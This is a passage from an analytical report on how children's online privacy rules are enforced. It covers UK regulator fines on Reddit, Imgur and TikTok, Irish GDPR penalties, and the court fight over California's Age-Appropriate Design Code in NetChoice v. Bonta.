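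Reddit's revenue was $1.3 billion in 2024 and has grown since, so the legal limit on its fine, 4% of worldwide turnover, was more than $50 million. It was fined nearly $19 million, about 1.5% of its 2024 revenue. MediaLab's fine was much smaller. According to the *MediaLab penalty notice* (2026), the ICO starts from the seriousness of the breach, takes account of turnover and then adjusts for other factors. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026) adds that the regulator considered MediaLab's acceptance of the findings and its promise to fix the problems if Imgur returned to the UK.

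### How long the cases took

TikTok's fine became final more than six years after the conduct had ended. The company argued that its users' videos were artistic expression, and so fell under the special treatment that data protection law gives to journalism, art, literature and academic work. The Upper Tribunal rejected this on 5 August 2026. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* that the tribunal found TikTok had made a commercial choice not to verify the ages users gave, which was why so many underage children got in. TikTok dropped its case the following month, saying that it still disagreed with the decision and that the decision covered a historical period.

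The two later cases went faster. The ICO announced its investigations of Imgur and Reddit in March 2025 and fined both companies within a year. Reddit appealed, and the tribunal listed a hearing for March 2027. On 4 December 2026, the ICO announced that Reddit had withdrawn its appeal (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Like TikTok, Reddit maintained that the ICO was wrong. Its spokesperson said the company was "putting this matter behind us" (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). The TikTok ruling may have made Reddit less hopeful of winning, although Reddit has said nothing to confirm this.

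But the investigations started late. The Imgur fine covers conduct from September 2021, when the ICO began to apply the code, and the ICO opened that investigation three and a half years later. In February 2026, it issued its first penalty for conduct that took place while the code applied.

### Imgur's departure

The ICO told MediaLab, Imgur's owner, on 10 September 2025 that it intended to fine the company. Twenty days later, Imgur blocked users in the UK. The ICO's *Update on Imgur investigation* (2025) called this "a commercial decision taken by the company". *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, said the timing clearly reflected how serious the findings were. These accounts are compatible, because a small company may well decide that age checks and parental consent would cost more than its British users bring in.

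Leaving Britain ends Imgur's breach because the site no longer uses British children's data. However, it cuts off every British adult and leaves the design unchanged for children elsewhere. The children who used Imgur may have moved to a site with weaker protections. A count of design changes, like the ones researchers made for 2021, would not include Imgur's departure.

Ofcom has had more trouble of this kind. In October 2026 its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines it had issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account by the political website Guido Fawkes that four of the fined sites had blocked UK users and three were carrying on unchanged. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Dawes accepting that Ofcom might at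 some point have to give up on the money if foreign courts got in the way. Byrne is a lawyer for 4chan, an American message board that Ofcom fined and that is fighting it in the American courts, so his reading is partisan, but the non-payment isn't in dispute.

A fine therefore puts pressure mainly on companies that have something to lose in the country. TikTok and Reddit had good reason to settle with the regulator because they wanted to stay in its market. A message board with no staff, servers or assets in Britain can ignore the fine, and a site with few British users can leave the market.

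### The supervision behind the fines

Most of the ICO's work on the code has involved letters and meetings. In April 2024 it started a two-year programme on social media and video-sharing platforms. Staff reviewed 34 platforms by opening accounts as children of different ages and recording the settings, much as the European Commission's testers had done in 2009. By August 2024 the ICO was questioning 11 platforms, and by May 2025 it had raised concerns with 17.

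The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (November 2025), an interim review, covers the programme up to 31 May 2025. By then, the ICO had contacted 32 platforms and formally asked 24 for information, and 23 of those had replied. It had sent four of them information notices, which are legally binding demands, and opened two investigations. Forty-five people spent part of their time on the work, equivalent to about 22 full-time staff.

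| Subject | Platforms contacted | Made changes | Planned changes | Needed no changes | Still in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation feeds | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Location | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Age assurance and under-13s | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Eight platforms made changes in total, and some appear in more than one row. The remainder are platforms that left the UK or that the ICO dropped from a topic.

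The row on private profiles is the most interesting because they were the best-known change of 2021. Nearly four years after the ICO began to apply the code, 11 of the 21 platforms it contacted about them had only just improved their settings or still planned to. The ICO chose whom to contact partly on risk, so the proportion across all platforms is probably lower. Even so, the default that TikTok and Instagram introduced in 2021 had not spread to all other platforms by itself. The four platforms that had made changes did not all make accounts private, since the ICO also counted extra warnings and notifications as improvements.

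### How many children the changes reached

The ICO estimates that the eight platforms' changes affected at least 747,000 British children aged 3 to 17 (6% of that age group), including 519,000 aged 13 to 17 (13% of that age group). It based this on a survey of which platforms children use and on population figures. The minimum avoids counting a child twice for using two platforms. If each platform's child users are added up, and platforms that were only planning changes are included, the total rises to as many as 3 million.

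These counts include all children who use a platform that changed something, even those who never saw the new warning. The ICO did not yet have evidence of how children experienced the changes.

The eight platforms that changed were probably smaller services. Far more than 13% of British teenagers use each of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, so the minimum would have been much higher if any of the four had changed a setting for all its teenage users. The largest platforms may already have done in 2021 most of what a letter could persuade them to do. The low percentage also means that a year's work by 22 people reached relatively few children, though they spent part of that time on research and investigations whose effects would come later.

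### Whether the ICO's questions caused the changes

The review has better evidence on causes than the 2021 announcements, because the ICO asked companies what they would have done otherwise. The evidence is still thin, since the ICO's own economists wrote the review and interviewed only three companies, all of which the ICO regulates and all of which had an interest in sounding cooperative.

Dailymotion, a French video site, gave the ICO the most credit. It added a plain-language summary of its terms and a message that reminds children, before they upload a video, not to reveal personal information. The company said it would have done something anyway, but later and differently, and that it hadn't thought of some of these measures until the ICO raised them. The measures took a few hours' work, and Dailymotion introduced them in the UK first and then worldwide.

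The social network X stopped showing advertisements to under-18s, removed their option to share a precise location, and set up a help centre for children and parents. It would have changed its advertising anyway to match its global policy, but couldn't say whether it would have made the other changes.

Yubo, the social app that estimates every new user's age, improved its paperwork and shared an impact assessment with the ICO. It also stopped advertising to children, which the code does not require and the ICO had not recommended. Yubo said the regulator's general expectations had let it make that decision without long internal arguments. It complained that producing documents for regulators took time away from other compliance work.

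In the accounts from both Dailymotion and Yubo, an outside request sped up change by giving people inside the company who already wanted it a reason to put it first. This supports the idea that the code brought forward some changes in 2021 that would have come eventually without it.

ICO staff were fairly confident that most of the changes were at least partly due to the programme, but they were judging their own work. The review also lists other influences, including Ofcom, foreign regulators and public concern. It excludes changes unrelated to the programme from its total for children, such as one of the four on private profiles.

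In March 2025 the ICO published a table that named each platform and described its settings for children. This was one of the cheapest measures, and it seems to have worked well. Platforms that had ignored earlier letters began to respond once they knew the table was coming, and some made changes before the ICO had contacted them directly. Thirteen of the 32 platforms said they had made or planned improvements on subjects the ICO had not asked about. Public testing may have had a similar effect in the EU's voluntary scheme. Publishing results does not require a statute, although the ICO could also threaten to investigate platforms that did nothing.

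### Recommendation feeds

The ICO has made least progress on recommendation feeds. None of the seven platforms it contacted had changed anything. It invited two to take part in voluntary audits of their recommendation systems, but both declined and offered to talk instead. The ICO then used its legal powers. In March 2025 it began investigating how TikTok uses data about 13- to 17-year-olds to choose what they see.

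TikTok also appealed against an information notice requiring it to answer questions about its recommendations to that age group. The News International reports that it dropped the appeal in September 2026, a year and a half after the investigation opened. Anyone can check whether an account is private by opening one, but a regulator needs the company's records to find out how a feed uses a child's data, and a company that doesn't want to share them can delay for a long time.

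### Ireland's fines over default settings

The Irish fines are the only ones in the table that punished the kind of setting the UK code is mainly about. Their legal basis was the GDPR, since the Irish regulator's guidance on children's data had no statutory force and was not final until December 2021, after the conduct in both cases. Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company to design its service so that, by default, it does not expose personal data to an indefinite number of people. A public account for a 13-year-old exposes the child's data in this way.

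The ICO had the same article to work with, and the more specific UK code, but it never used the code to fine anyone over a default setting. This may partly reflect the code's success. The largest platforms had changed the most obvious settings by the time it applied, and platforms that received letters later often agreed to change. The ICO may also have been cautious. A fine for having no age checks is easy to defend because the company either had them or didn't, whereas a company fined over a default could argue that it had a compelling reason for the setting.

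The fines differ in size mostly because of procedure and turnover. Ireland's regulator acts for the whole EU, so a case covers children in every member state. Other national regulators can object to a draft decision, and if they can't agree, a board of all the EU's data protection authorities settles the dispute. This happened in both cases. Meta and TikTok's owner are also far larger than Reddit, and the maximum fine grows with turnover.

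Ireland opened its Instagram case in September 2020, ten months before Instagram made new teenage accounts private. Because the open investigation covered that setting, it is a strong alternative to the UK code as an explanation for the change. The Irish investigation of TikTok can't explain that company's change, because TikTok made younger teenagers' accounts private in January 2021, eight months before the investigation began.

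TikTok's response to its Irish fine is a clearer example of a penalty changing a default. TikTok had been letting 17-year-olds skip the choice between a public and a private account, which gave them a public one. When Ireland announced the €345 million fine in September 2023, the company said that new users aged 16 and 17 would soon find "private" already selected. The fine, imposed under a general law, seems to have brought about a change that the UK code had specifically called for since 2021 but had not achieved without a fine.

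In July 2026, Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) reported another finding against TikTok, this time under the Digital Services Act.

So a regulator can punish bad defaults without a children's code. But companies learned what the GDPR required of them only after the fact, from the Irish decisions of 2022 and 2023. The British code set out its requirements in advance, and companies made most of their changes before the fines.

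### Ofcom's demands in 2026

Ofcom has combined public demands with the threat of much larger fines, up to £18 million or 10% of revenue. In May 2026 it published replies from the six services it had criticised in March. These are the companies' own accounts of what they do and plan to do, so they are about as reliable as the self-declarations of 2009. But unlike the European Commission in 2009, Ofcom can demand records and penalise companies for wrong answers.

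On 16 July Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok protects children from harmful content, according to Tate's *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). Ofcom is looking in particular at how TikTok establishes users' ages. TikTok relies on age inference, which means judging a user's age from their behaviour on the app. Kate Davies of Ofcom told the BBC that the regulator's guidance does not list this as an effective method. TikTok replied that it was confident it met its obligations and that its main competitors use the same technology, according to ChinaTechNews's *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). If they do, the result will matter to them too.

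Meta, X and TikTok also challenged Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation in court. They lost because they failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

### Whether penalties drove the changes

The ICO had not yet fined anyone over children's data when platforms made their changes in 2021, so no ICO fine can have caused them. TikTok made younger teenagers' accounts private more than two years before its British fine, and Instagram changed its default setting 14 months before its Irish one.

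The prospect of a fine could still have mattered. In 2021 companies knew that the ICO had fined British Airways £20 million the previous October over a data breach, and the American settlement with YouTube was also recent. Nobody yet knew how strictly the ICO would apply the code, and that uncertainty can influence companies for a while, since a cautious company would prepare for a strict regulator.

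This effect should also weaken over time. By 2024 the code had applied for more than two years without a fine, so a company deciding whether to spend money on a new default could reasonably have concluded that the risk was small. The four large companies shifted to optional tools around that time, which fits this explanation but may have had other causes.

Reddit and Imgur are better evidence about the limits of an unenforced code. Both were well-known services with many young users, yet they went almost four years or more after September 2021 without checking anyone's age. Reddit did not assess the risks to children until January 2025, and Imgur did not assess them at all in that period. Publicity and good intentions had not been enough, though these two services may be unusual, since the ICO investigated them because they looked bad.

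It is harder to say what prompted Reddit's changes, but its age checks look more like a response to the Online Safety Act than to the ICO. The company carried out its impact assessment in January 2025, after the ICO had begun reviewing platforms but before it announced an investigation. Reddit introduced age checks in July, when the ICO sent its provisional findings and Ofcom's codes on protecting children took effect. Those codes call for strong age checks on pornography and other harmful material, and Reddit's checks cover mature content. New users only have to state their age, which the ICO still considers inadequate.

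Researchers will soon be able to see whether the Reddit fine deters other platforms. The ICO says it is now looking at platforms that rely mainly on users to state their own age, and Wood's second study found 11 platforms that used no other check. If most of them introduce real checks over the next year, the fine may be part of the reason. Its effect will again be hard to separate from other causes, because the planned ban on under-16s will require better age checks on some platforms whatever the ICO does.

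## The court fight over California's design code

California's design code was due to take effect on 1 July 2024, but litigation kept the state from enforcing any of it until April 2026. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, twice persuaded a federal judge to block the whole law, and both times an appeals court threw out most of her order. About half of the law's requirements are now in force, including high-privacy default settings and limits on tracking a child's location. The courts have blocked nearly all the others. They found that the duty to write impact assessments probably forces companies to express opinions, and that the limits on data use and manipulative design are probably too vague to follow.

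Every ruling so far has concerned a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while judges decide the case. To get one, NetChoice had to show that it was likely to win, that its members would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favoured blocking the law. California contested little besides the first condition. The rulings are therefore predictions about who will win, and no court has yet made a final decision on whether any part of the law is constitutional.

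### What California copied and what it added

The legislature passed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. Most of the act's requirements have a counterpart among the UK Children's Code's 15 standards. Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the legislature took these provisions directly from the UK and left the courts to test them against the First Amendment's free speech protections.

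California's law is narrower than the UK code in some respects. The UK code applies even to sole traders, while California's law covers only for-profit businesses that have more than $25 million in annual revenue, that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The law also excludes physical products, so it has no equivalent of the UK standard on connected toys.

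California's code is more demanding in other respects. Its impact assessments had to cover not only the use of data but also whether a service could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. A company had to write the assessment before launching anything children were likely to use, plan how to reduce the risks, and give the assessment to the state's Attorney General on request.

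California also went further than the UK on manipulative design. The UK standard on nudges covers data and privacy choices. California's ban on "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine a user's free choice, covers those and also steering a child into any action that the company has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

The UK and California codes differ most in their penalties. The UK code carries no fine of its own, whereas California's Attorney General can sue for up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. If an app negligently collected the location of 200,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. But the Act gives companies that are substantially complying with the duty to write assessments 90 days to fix a problem after a written warning.

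### The companies behind the lawsuit

NetChoice filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) on 14 December 2022. NetChoice's members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction against California children's online safety* (2026) also names Elon Musk's X, Legal Newsline names TikTok's parent company, and Wood names Snap.

The group that sued therefore included all four companies in Wood's count, although three of them had told legislators that they were acting on the UK code. The companies had some reason to treat the two codes differently, even though their positions look inconsistent. California's code set penalties for each child and required companies to write about harmful content. Companies can also ask American courts to strike down a law, whereas British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A trade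 association also represents many members with different interests. Still, a company that already gives American teenagers private accounts by default would struggle to call that requirement an unbearable burden. NetChoice later dropped its separate challenge to that requirement.

The complaint made six claims. NetChoice argued that the Act:

- violated freedom of speech;
- was too vague to follow;
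- breached the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, by making companies hand over internal documents;
- regulated business outside California;
- conflicted with the federal children's privacy law, COPPA;
- conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

On 18 September 2023, Judge Freeman of the district court blocked the entire law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2023), a suit against California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. She accepted that the state had a substantial interest in children's well-being, but found it had not shown that the Act would serve that interest. She concluded that the provisions NetChoice had challenged probably violated the First Amendment and could not be separated from the rest. Because this decided the motion, she did not rule on the other claims. The state appealed the following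 month.

### Why the impact assessments failed

On 16 August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept the block on the impact assessments and lifted most of the rest of the block.

The court reasoned that the assessments compelled speech because they required a company to give the state its opinion on whether its own service might harm children. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The court also found that the requirement would turn companies into censors for the state, because they had to reduce any risk they identified, including the risk from lawful content.

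Suppose a video site hosts clips about eating disorders, some of which help people recover. The Act would require the site to state in writing whether these clips could harm a child and how it would reduce the danger. Because the Attorney General might read the answer, the site's safest course would be to remove all the clips, including the helpful ones.

The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free speech law. The state must prove that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and the law will normally fail if a less restrictive measure would work. The court thought California could protect children without making companies produce and disclose "highly subjective opinions" about content.

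California replied that the assessments were about data and did not regulate content, since they covered risks from a company's "data management practices". But the factors the Act required companies to consider under that heading included harmful content, algorithms and media that plays automatically. The court concluded that a company could not complete the assessment without judging content.

Losing the assessments matters because they were the state's main way to find out what companies knew about the risks of their services. In Britain, the ICO fined Reddit and Imgur partly for failing to carry out such assessments. A narrower requirement, limited to how a company collects and uses data, would avoid much of the court's objection, though companies would still have to produce a written assessment.

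### The facial challenge standard

The Ninth Circuit lifted most of the rest of the injunction because of *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024 while California's appeal was pending. That case was about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks moderate posts. The Court also clarified how courts should judge a **facial challenge**, which is a claim that a law is unconstitutional in general. In an **as-applied challenge**, a company argues only that the law is unconstitutional when the state uses it against that company.

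In most areas of law, someone bringing a facial challenge must show that the law would not be valid in any circumstances, or that it has no plainly legitimate scope. The standard in free speech cases is lower but still strict. The challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. The court must first work out everyone the law covers and what it requires each of them to do, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh those against the rest.

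A hypothetical law applies to 1,000 online businesses. It clearly burdens the speech of 50 news sites and social networks, but only makes the other 950, such as ticket sellers and payment apps, change a few privacy settings. The 50 might each win an as-applied challenge, but a facial challenge would probably fail. It would also fail if the challenger showed how the law affects the 50 but not the other 950, because the court could not compare the two groups. The real test involves more judgment than counting, but the Ninth Circuit refers to a "denominator" of uses that the challenger must establish.

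The impact assessment requirement failed even under this standard because every business had to write one, so the same problem arose every time. The court said that most of the other provisions did not necessarily affect speech in most of their uses, and it sent the case back to Judge Freeman to reconsider them.

### The second injunction

NetChoice responded with a new argument designed to meet the *Moody* standard. It attacked the definition that decides which businesses the law covers, rather than challenging each provision separately. It argued that if this definition depended on content, so would every application of the law, and strict scrutiny would apply to all of it.

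The Act covers a service that is "likely to be accessed by children", and gives six indicators:

- The service is directed to children, as COPPA defines this.
- Reliable evidence about its audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
- It carries advertisements marketed to children.
- It is substantially similar to a service that a significant number of children routinely use.
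- Its design includes things known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities who appeal to them.
- The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of its audience.

Judge Freeman heard arguments in January 2025 and accepted NetChoice's reasoning on 13 March, holding that nobody could apply these indicators without evaluating content. The state compared the definition to a city rule that treated signs differently depending on whether they advertised something at the same location. The Supreme Court had upheld that rule as content-neutral, even though an official had to read each sign to apply it. Freeman thought the comparison failed because the city's rule depended only on where a sign stood, while California's definition singled out material that appeals to children.

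She then applied strict scrutiny to the whole law. The state argued only that the test did not apply and did not try to show that the law met it. She considered the evidence anyway. The state's expert, Jenny Radesky, a doctor, linked children's time online to lost sleep, bullying and sexual exploitation. NetChoice's expert, the psychology professor Christopher Ferguson, said there was no proof that online media caused mental health problems. Freeman found that with the experts in conflict, the state had not proved that the Act would reduce harm. She also found that it had not explained why a less restrictive law would not be enough.

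Freeman also blocked seven provisions individually, in case she was wrong about the definition. She blocked the limits on data use and dark patterns because they were vague, though she thought NetChoice was unlikely to win a facial free speech challenge to those limits by themselves. She rejected, at least for now, the arguments based on COPPA, Section 230 and business outside California, partly because the two sides had said too little about them.

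California had agreed to delay enforcement until 5 April 2025 so that she could write her decision. The state appealed again on 11 April.

### The ruling of March 2026

The same three Ninth Circuit judges who ruled in 2024 decided the second appeal on 12 March 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion.

The court held that a service needs to meet only one of the six indicators to be covered. Two depend on how many children use the service, which a company can establish from audience data it often already has. The state named services that children can use and that mostly don't publish content, including Lyft, Ticketmaster, PayPal and Peloton. NetChoice did not squarely address these examples. It argued that a service's audience depends largely on its content, but gave no legal authority or evidence.

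NetChoice lost because it had the burden of proof and nobody had established the facts. The court did not find that the law covers these companies, and it acknowledged that few children may routinely use ride-hailing apps. The judges also conceded that a full survey of the businesses a broad internet law covers might be "unrealistic".

The standard is therefore open to the objection that the broader a law is, the harder it becomes to challenge. The court answered that NetChoice could have brought as-applied challenges for some of its members. NetChoice had included such claims in its amended complaint but gave them one sentence in its motion. It had reasons to prefer a facial challenge, which is harder to win but would protect the whole industry at once. An as-applied challenge would protect only particular companies and make them explain in court how their products work.

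A covered business must estimate children's ages with a certainty that suits the risks of its data practices, or give every user the protections meant for children. Freeman thought this would make companies collect sensitive information and limit what people could see. The appeals court found nothing in the provision's wording that restricts content, and noted that a company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the children's protections. Freeman had also not addressed the state's evidence of age-estimation methods that need no new data.

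NetChoice still has a promising argument against the age rule. The rule uses the phrase "data management practices", which also appears in the blocked assessment rule, where it includes harmful content. If the phrase means the same thing in the age rule, a company would have to judge its content to decide how carefully to check ages, but not if the phrase has its ordinary meaning. The court left Judge Freeman to decide which meaning applies.

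A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. The court agreed that four limits on data use and the ban on dark patterns probably fail to do this, because the phrases "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests of children" are too vague. The state offered clear cases, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges considered these extreme and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the Act gives no guidance. They also noted that some of the wording refers to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable because one of them reacted badly.

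California argued that family courts apply a "best interests" standard all the time. But a family judge looks at one child's circumstances after hearing evidence, while a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. The state also pointed out that the law punishes companies only for harm they know about or have reason to know about. The court replied that this doesn't help if a company can't tell which effects count as harm.

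Companies' right to fix a problem within 90 days of a warning depended on the assessments, so it had been blocked along with them in 2024. NetChoice argued that the legislature would never have passed the law without that right, so the rest of the Act should be blocked too. Under California law, the question is whether the legislature would have preferred what remains to no law at all. Judge Freeman had sided with NetChoice because lawmakers considered versions with no warning period and with a 45-day one before passing the bill with 90 days.

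The Ninth Circuit found the evidence inconclusive because the legislature had changed several other parts of the bill in the same weeks of August 2022, and nobody could tell which change had won the votes. The court lifted the block on the remaining provisions and told Freeman to reconsider. For now, because NetChoice won its challenge to the assessments, its members don't have the warning period that the legislature gave them.

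### Which requirements are in force

The Ninth Circuit's ruling took effect on 3 April 2026, when the court issued its mandate, the formal order that returns a case to the lower court. According to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley, many provisions took effect that day. The table lists the Act's 18 requirements, with closely related ones in the same row.

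| California requirement | Section 1798.99.31 | Closest UK standard | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to children, plan to reduce them, give assessments to the Attorney General | (a)(1)–(4) | 2. Impact assessments | Blocked | Probably compels speech |
| Estimate children's ages or protect all users as children | (a)(5) | 3. Age appropriate application | In force | NetChoice did not meet the facial standard |
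| Set high-privacy defaults | (a)(6) | 7. Default settings | In force | Not in NetChoice's second motion |
| Write policies in language suited to children | (a)(7) | 4. Transparency | In force | Not in NetChoice's second motion |
| Show a child when someone is monitoring or tracking them | (a)(8) | 11. Parental controls | In force | Never challenged individually |
| Enforce the company's own published rules | (a)(9) | 6. Policies and community standards | Disputed | Opinion is unclear |
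| Offer tools for privacy rights and reporting concerns | (a)(10) | 15. Online tools | In force | Never challenged individually |
| Avoid harmful uses of a child's data | (b)(1) | 5. Detrimental use | Blocked | Probably too vague |
| Avoid profiling children by default | (b)(2) | 12. Profiling | Blocked | Probably too vague |
| Avoid collecting, selling, sharing or keeping unnecessary data | (b)(3) | 8. Data minimisation and 9. Data sharing | Blocked | Probably too vague |
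| Avoid using data for a new purpose | (b)(4) | None, though the GDPR has a similar rule | Blocked | Probably too vague |
| Avoid collecting precise location by default, and show a sign while collecting it | (b)(5)–(6) | 10. Geolocation | In force | Never challenged individually |
| Avoid dark patterns | (b)(7) | 13. Nudge techniques | Blocked | Probably too vague |
| Use age-check data only to check ages, and delete it afterwards | (b)(8) | 3. Age appropriate application | In force | Never challenged individually |

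Nine of the California code's requirements are blocked, eight are in force and one is in dispute. Of the four UK standards that most affect what a child sees on screen, California can enforce its versions of the ones on default settings and geolocation, but not the ones on profiling and nudges.

The code requires companies to enforce their own published rules, but it is disputed whether that requirement is now in effect. It could be important, since those rules usually include a minimum age. Judge Freeman blocked it in 2025, and the state did not appeal that part of her order. The Ninth Circuit first said that the provision was "not at issue", but ended its opinion by lifting "the remainder" of the injunction. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, treats the requirement as still blocked because nobody appealed. Wiley lists it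 among the provisions now in effect, while Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the conflict without settling it. The literal wording favours Wiley's reading, but courts seldom undo something that neither side asked them to review. Judge Freeman may have to clarify whether the requirement is still blocked.

The 2024 appeal ruling, as quoted in Freeman's 2025 order, lists the high-privacy defaults and the duty to write policies that children can understand among the provisions NetChoice originally attacked. Marmor and DLA Piper's *The Ninth Circuit's Latest CAADCA Ruling* (2026) both say that NetChoice never individually challenged either provision, which is true only of its second motion.

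The rule on defaults may still be vulnerable. It lets a company choose a less private setting if the company can demonstrate a compelling reason that this is "in the best interests of children". The blocked limits on collecting and reusing data contain the same phrase, also only in an exception. A company could have complied with those limits without relying on the exception, but the Ninth Circuit blocked them anyway. NetChoice could point to the court's reasoning if it now challenged the rule on defaults.

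The UK code's exceptions use very similar language, but the vagueness probably causes less trouble there because companies can ask the regulator what it expects and face no penalty for breaking the code alone. California turned the same broad principles into rules with penalties for each child. Marmor notes that other American states, including Maryland, have also used the phrase.

### How both sides claimed victory

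NetChoice called the ruling "a major victory" the day it was issued, according to MLex's *NetChoice calls appeals court decision on Calif. kids' code 'a major victory'* (2026). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting the law, called the same ruling "a huge win" for families.

On its case page, NetChoice says that five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked. The five are the four limits on data use and the ban on dark patterns, and the sixth is age estimation. The count is accurate for the provisions before the appeals court, but it omits the rule on enforcing published policies, which NetChoice had also challenged. It also omits the seven requirements that NetChoice's second motion did not single out, all of which are now in force. NetChoice also says that the court found a majority of the law unconstitutional. That is wrong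 because half of the 18 requirements are blocked, or ten if the disputed one is included, and because the courts have so far found only that they are *probably* unconstitutional.

The law's supporters compared the ruling with the earlier injunction, which had blocked the whole Act. Afterwards, only about half of it was blocked. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), from an American privacy group that had also filed a brief, emphasised that the court had reversed most of the injunction. Johnson (2026), who wrote Common Sense Media's brief, makes the same point about both appeals in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. Their account of the injunction is fair, but it gives little detail on which provisions survived, and the limits on profiling and manipulative design were among the most ambitious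 in the law.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found only that NetChoice had not proved enough to block the whole Act, and it left open whether parts of the definition target speech. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling in saying that the court upheld the Act's constitutionality.

### Censorship or product design

NetChoice's main argument is that the law forces websites to censor content for the state. This describes the impact assessments well, and NetChoice has won on that point, but it doesn't fit most of the other requirements. A service can stop tracking a child's location or make a 13-year-old's account private without removing any posts. Even Judge Freeman, who blocked the whole law twice, did not think the free speech argument was likely to defeat the limits on data use when she considered them individually.

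The argument has more force on age estimation. If a company had to check ages strictly, adults who wanted to read something anonymously might stay away. NetChoice adds that companies would have to collect sensitive documents from everyone, which would make children's data less secure. But the Act lets companies give every user the protections meant for children instead. That has probably become easier since the courts blocked the limits on profiling and on reusing data. A company that does so now mainly has to give adults clear policies, control over their location data, and private default settings that they can change. So NetChoice's success against the other provisions has weakened its case against the age estimation provision.

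California argues that the law regulates data and design. The wording of the requirements now in force supports this, since none of them governs what a company may publish. But the state's position is weakest on the parts it has promoted most. Legal Newsline quotes Bonta as wanting to eliminate "manipulative techniques" that keep children online for hours. The ban on dark patterns and the limits on harmful data use come closest to that aim, and both are blocked.

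Recommendation feeds make it even harder to separate data use from speech, because a feed uses a child's data to choose which speech the child sees. One of the state's examples of harmful data use was recommending alcohol or gambling to a child. California has had more success in court with a separate, more specific law on addictive feeds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that a judge refused to block it in August, reasoning that a personalised feed mirrors the user's own interests.

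The state's case is also weak on evidence. If a court applies strict scrutiny again when it makes a final decision, California will have to prove that the law directly reduces real harm, and the UK code's record does not yet provide that proof.

Specific requirements, such as keeping location off and showing a sign while it is on, are the most secure in court. The UK experience also suggested that companies respond better to specific rules than to general duties. A legislature that wanted to revive California's blocked provisions could name particular practices, such as a countdown timer that pushes a child to share data, instead of banning whatever harms a child's well-being.

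### What has happened since

The case is back with Judge Freeman. She has to decide whether the age rule refers to content, whether the Act can stand without its 90-day warning, and, once both sides have produced more evidence, how far the definition of covered services reaches. NetChoice can bring its as-applied claims again, or challenge provisions it left out of its second motion.

In March, Marmor thought the state might agree to hold off enforcing the law, as it had in early 2025. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of such an agreement, a third injunction, or any case brought by the Attorney General under the Act. The state has therefore been able to act against companies for eight months without first giving 90 days' notice, but apparently has not.

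## Child safety changes in the United States without a working code

American children use the same platforms as British ones, but no state appears to have enforced a design code between 2021 and 2026. Younger American teenagers still got the main default settings introduced in 2021 at the same time as British teenagers. American 16- and 17-year-olds waited at least two years longer for Instagram to make their accounts private by default. The gap partly reversed in 2026, when lawsuits led Meta to accept limits on teenagers' use that the UK code does not require.

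### British changes in America

The platforms applied most of their 2021 changes in many countries at once, so Americans under 16 got private accounts on TikTok and Instagram when British teenagers did. No American law required these defaults for users over 13. The changes met a legal duty in Britain but were voluntary promises in the United States, and TikTok described its own changes that way to senators.

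The companies did less for older American teenagers. In Fairplay's 2022 tests, Instagram made accounts private by default for British 17-year-olds and TikTok offered them a private option, but American 17-year-olds got neither.

Most of the changes that began in the United States concerned children under 13, the only ones the federal privacy law, COPPA, protects. TikTok's version for under-13s and YouTube's limits on children's videos followed cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought under that law.

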